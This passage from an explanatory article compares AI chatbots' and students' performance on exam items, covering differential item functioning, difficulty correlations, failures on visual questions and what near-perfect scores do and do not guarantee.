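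Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the method to chatbots. They used a chemistry test with 22 items, which 931 high school students had taken, and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with more than 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, an older and a newer one from each company, answered each test 20 times. For each item, the researchers fitted the equation

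ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where P is the chance of a correct answer, R is the number of other items the candidate got right, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a student and a chatbot with the same R have the same chance. A non-zero β₃ means that the gap between them depends on ability. The researchers flagged an item if the terms containing G made a statistically significant and reasonably large improvement to the fit.

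They flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance exam items. The chemistry results look much like the invented example. The chatbots averaged 76% and the students 71%, but the two groups' published success rates on individual items have a correlation of −0.07. Knowing which items students found hard would not have helped predict which ones the chatbots failed.

| Chemistry item | What it involved | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
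|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Conservation of matter in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 16 | Following a concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 19 | Oxidation states and electron transfer | 37% | 80% |
| 6 | Diagrams of particles in solution | 92% | 48% |
| 14 | A gas calculation with several steps | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Gas volumes, with an important hint in the wording | 78% | 37% |

Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did well on items governed by clear rules, including some that exploit common student misconceptions. Students had the advantage on items that required interpreting diagrams, noticing subtle wording or keeping track of a long calculation. The experts knew which group each item favoured when they looked for explanations, and they didn't examine the unflagged items for comparison, so their account is more a hypothesis than a finding.

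The flags themselves are more reliable. As a control, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times. Their equation flagged none of the entrance exam items and only three chemistry items more than twice, none of which is in the table. A bigger concern is that they pooled old and new chatbots, so a 48% success rate could mean that the older ones nearly always failed and the newer ones nearly always passed. The method also can't detect a difference that affects every item equally, since it would treat this as higher ability.

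### Item difficulty on real exams

A larger comparison, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reached a rather different result. It gave 21 models, from Llama2-7B to GPT-5, more than 4,000 questions from American medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT. It treated the models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty from their answers, using the formula above with *a* fixed at 1. It then compared this estimate with the question's difficulty for real candidates.

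| Exam | Items | Correlation with human difficulty | All items that at least 90% of models solved | Hard items that at least 90% of models solved | Easy items that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

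"Hard" and "easy" here mean the thirds of the items that people found hardest and easiest. The correlations are low partly because the models solved so many of the items. If nearly all the models solve three quarters of the items, a few failures by the weakest models determine the order of difficulty among those items. The SAT also labels its questions only as easy, medium or hard, which limits how high the correlation can be. But the last column shows that the models almost never failed as a group on items that people found easy. They differed from people mainly by solving the hard items too.

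Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared the probability that each of 18 open-weights models assigned to the correct option with the share of students who chose that option. This probability can differ between items even when a model gets all of them right. They used 549 American school items in reading, history and economics, and 504 Cambridge reading items.

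The correlations between the models' confidence and how easy students found the questions were still weak. They were highest on the easiest Cambridge level, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On some fourth-grade history items they were negative, so the models were more confident on questions that students found harder. The models' results resembled each other much more than they resembled the students'. The models were also poor at predicting which wrong answers students would choose. They received written descriptions in place of images, which may explain part of the mismatch in history and economics, where images were more common.

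There are exceptions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, a 2026 paper on simulated students, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 recovered the order of difficulty well (correlation 0.83). It also cites a Brazilian study of 1,031 items from a national test, in which ten models underestimated the items' difficulty.

Models can predict question difficulty better when researchers ask them to imitate students. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), Acquaye, Huang and colleagues had open models play a class of students of varying ability and answer multiple-choice maths questions from a national American test. The simulated difficulties correlated with the real ones at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models that were weaker at maths gave better predictions. These results show that a model can contain useful information about what students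 find hard, but not that the model itself has difficulty with the same questions. The method may not work for every model, since Li and colleagues found that telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Across all 19 questions of the Dutch maths exam that de Winter and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, the shares of marks that students and GPT-4o earned had a correlation of about 0.37, although with so few questions this could be chance. GPT-4o lost a mark on a question where students averaged 71% of the marks, and got full marks on one where they averaged 37%. But it earned only half the marks on the question that students found hardest, and o1-preview's only mistake on its second attempt at the exam was on that question.

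### Figures and diagrams

The mismatch is much clearer on questions with pictures. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used a 21-item multiple-choice physics test about how motion looks from different viewpoints. Many of the items have hand-drawn illustrations. It is a university test rather than a school exam, but it was not online when the researchers tested the models, so contamination is very unlikely.

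Each model answered every item 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. Yet on one item that about 84% of the students got right, GPT-5.2 was wrong all 30 times because it misread the picture. On another, about a liquid on a slope, Flash scored 57%, Pro 33% and GPT-5.2 only 3%. When the models were wrong, they tended to repeat the same wrong option, while the students' mistakes were spread over several options. Asking a model the same question many times and taking its most common answer won't correct such an error.

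GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on its settings. The researchers had turned off its reasoning mode to control how random its answers were. With reasoning on, its average rose to about 85%, and its score on one item rose from 7% to 90%. Wording also affected its answers to one item, whose English translation used "comoving", a word with a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 answered that item wrongly 97% of the time, but after the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80% of the time.

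The 2025 paper *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* found a "Perception-Cognition Gap" in three models' answers to the Earth Science exam. It left a direct comparison with students' misconceptions to future research. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people, involving tasks such as reading text in images and tracking objects.

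### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test the kind of basic skill that Ernest Davis said school exams leave out. The Google researchers wrote 136 original questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. The tasks include counting mugs in a picture, sorting a list and following simple rules for rearranging letters.

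The study tested 18 models, asked each question six times, and calculated two scores from the answers. The first is the chance of a correct answer on a single try. The second is much stricter: the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a group four times. The five most consistent models scored between 96% and 98% on the first measure but averaged 85.8% on the second.

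| Model | Single try, all questions | Strict measure, all questions | Strict measure, maths and rule-following | Strict measure, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

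Some of the gap arises because errors add up over many answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

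The researchers estimated that 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to fix these errors. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

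Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail close variants of it. In most groups of four variants where one of the better models made a mistake, it got the other three questions right every time. This makes it hard to infer a skill from a single exam item. Different models often failed on the same variant, though. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, while the other three caused few errors.

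Kelly and colleagues also compared the models with people across 19 types of task and found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

This reversal may be partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. In areas where models are strong, such as logic, the researchers may have had to write trickier questions to make a model fail, which more people would also have got wrong. The human and model figures also cover different sets of questions, so only the order of the tasks is comparable.

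The strict scores also lack a human benchmark. People answered only the original question in each group, and only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 answers right. People got 90.8% of the final set right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three in four people solved. The study is strong evidence that models still fail on some very simple visual tasks, but it doesn't show that models are less consistent than people overall.

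### When a model gets nearly everything right

One reply to all this is that it matters less where a model's errors fall if it makes hardly any. A simple calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose a model earns a share s of the marks on an exam, and one type of item accounts for a share w of the marks. Even if every lost mark came from that type, the model must have earned at least

1 − (1 − s) ÷ w

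of the marks on it. If the result is negative, the lower limit is zero.

| Overall score | Type is half the exam | Type is a tenth of the exam | Type is a fiftieth of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 96% | 80% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test-taker can score 50% and still get every question in the easy half of the paper wrong, which is why the student and the model in the first example could differ so much. The same applies to the 2019 network's score of 35%. A model that scores 98% must have done well on every common type of question, whichever ones it missed. Li and colleagues' results support this reply for text questions, because most models failed almost none of the questions that people found easy.

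The reply is much weaker for rare types of item, because a model can score 98% and still fail every question of a type worth only 2% of the marks. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on the physics test but got one of the 21 items wrong 43% of the time. A teacher who plans to use a model's answers to a particular question needs to check how well the model does on that question rather than rely on its average.

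For skills that the exam leaves out, w is zero and the calculation gives no guarantee, even with full marks. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 of the Korean questions correctly, but nobody could have predicted from that score that it would get 8.8% of single tries wrong on *Humanity's First Exam*. Some of those failures were refusals rather than mistakes. The researchers had also chosen questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that models tend to fail, and the model had no tools on it, whereas it could run Python during the Korean exam. So 8.8% isn't an estimate of how often it fails on simple questions in everyday use.

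Testers often drop questions with figures, so the grade doesn't measure whether a model can interpret a graph. If the model gets full marks, a reader may still assume that it can, because a student with full marks almost certainly could. Studies that include pictures suggest that this is one of the least safe assumptions to make about a model.
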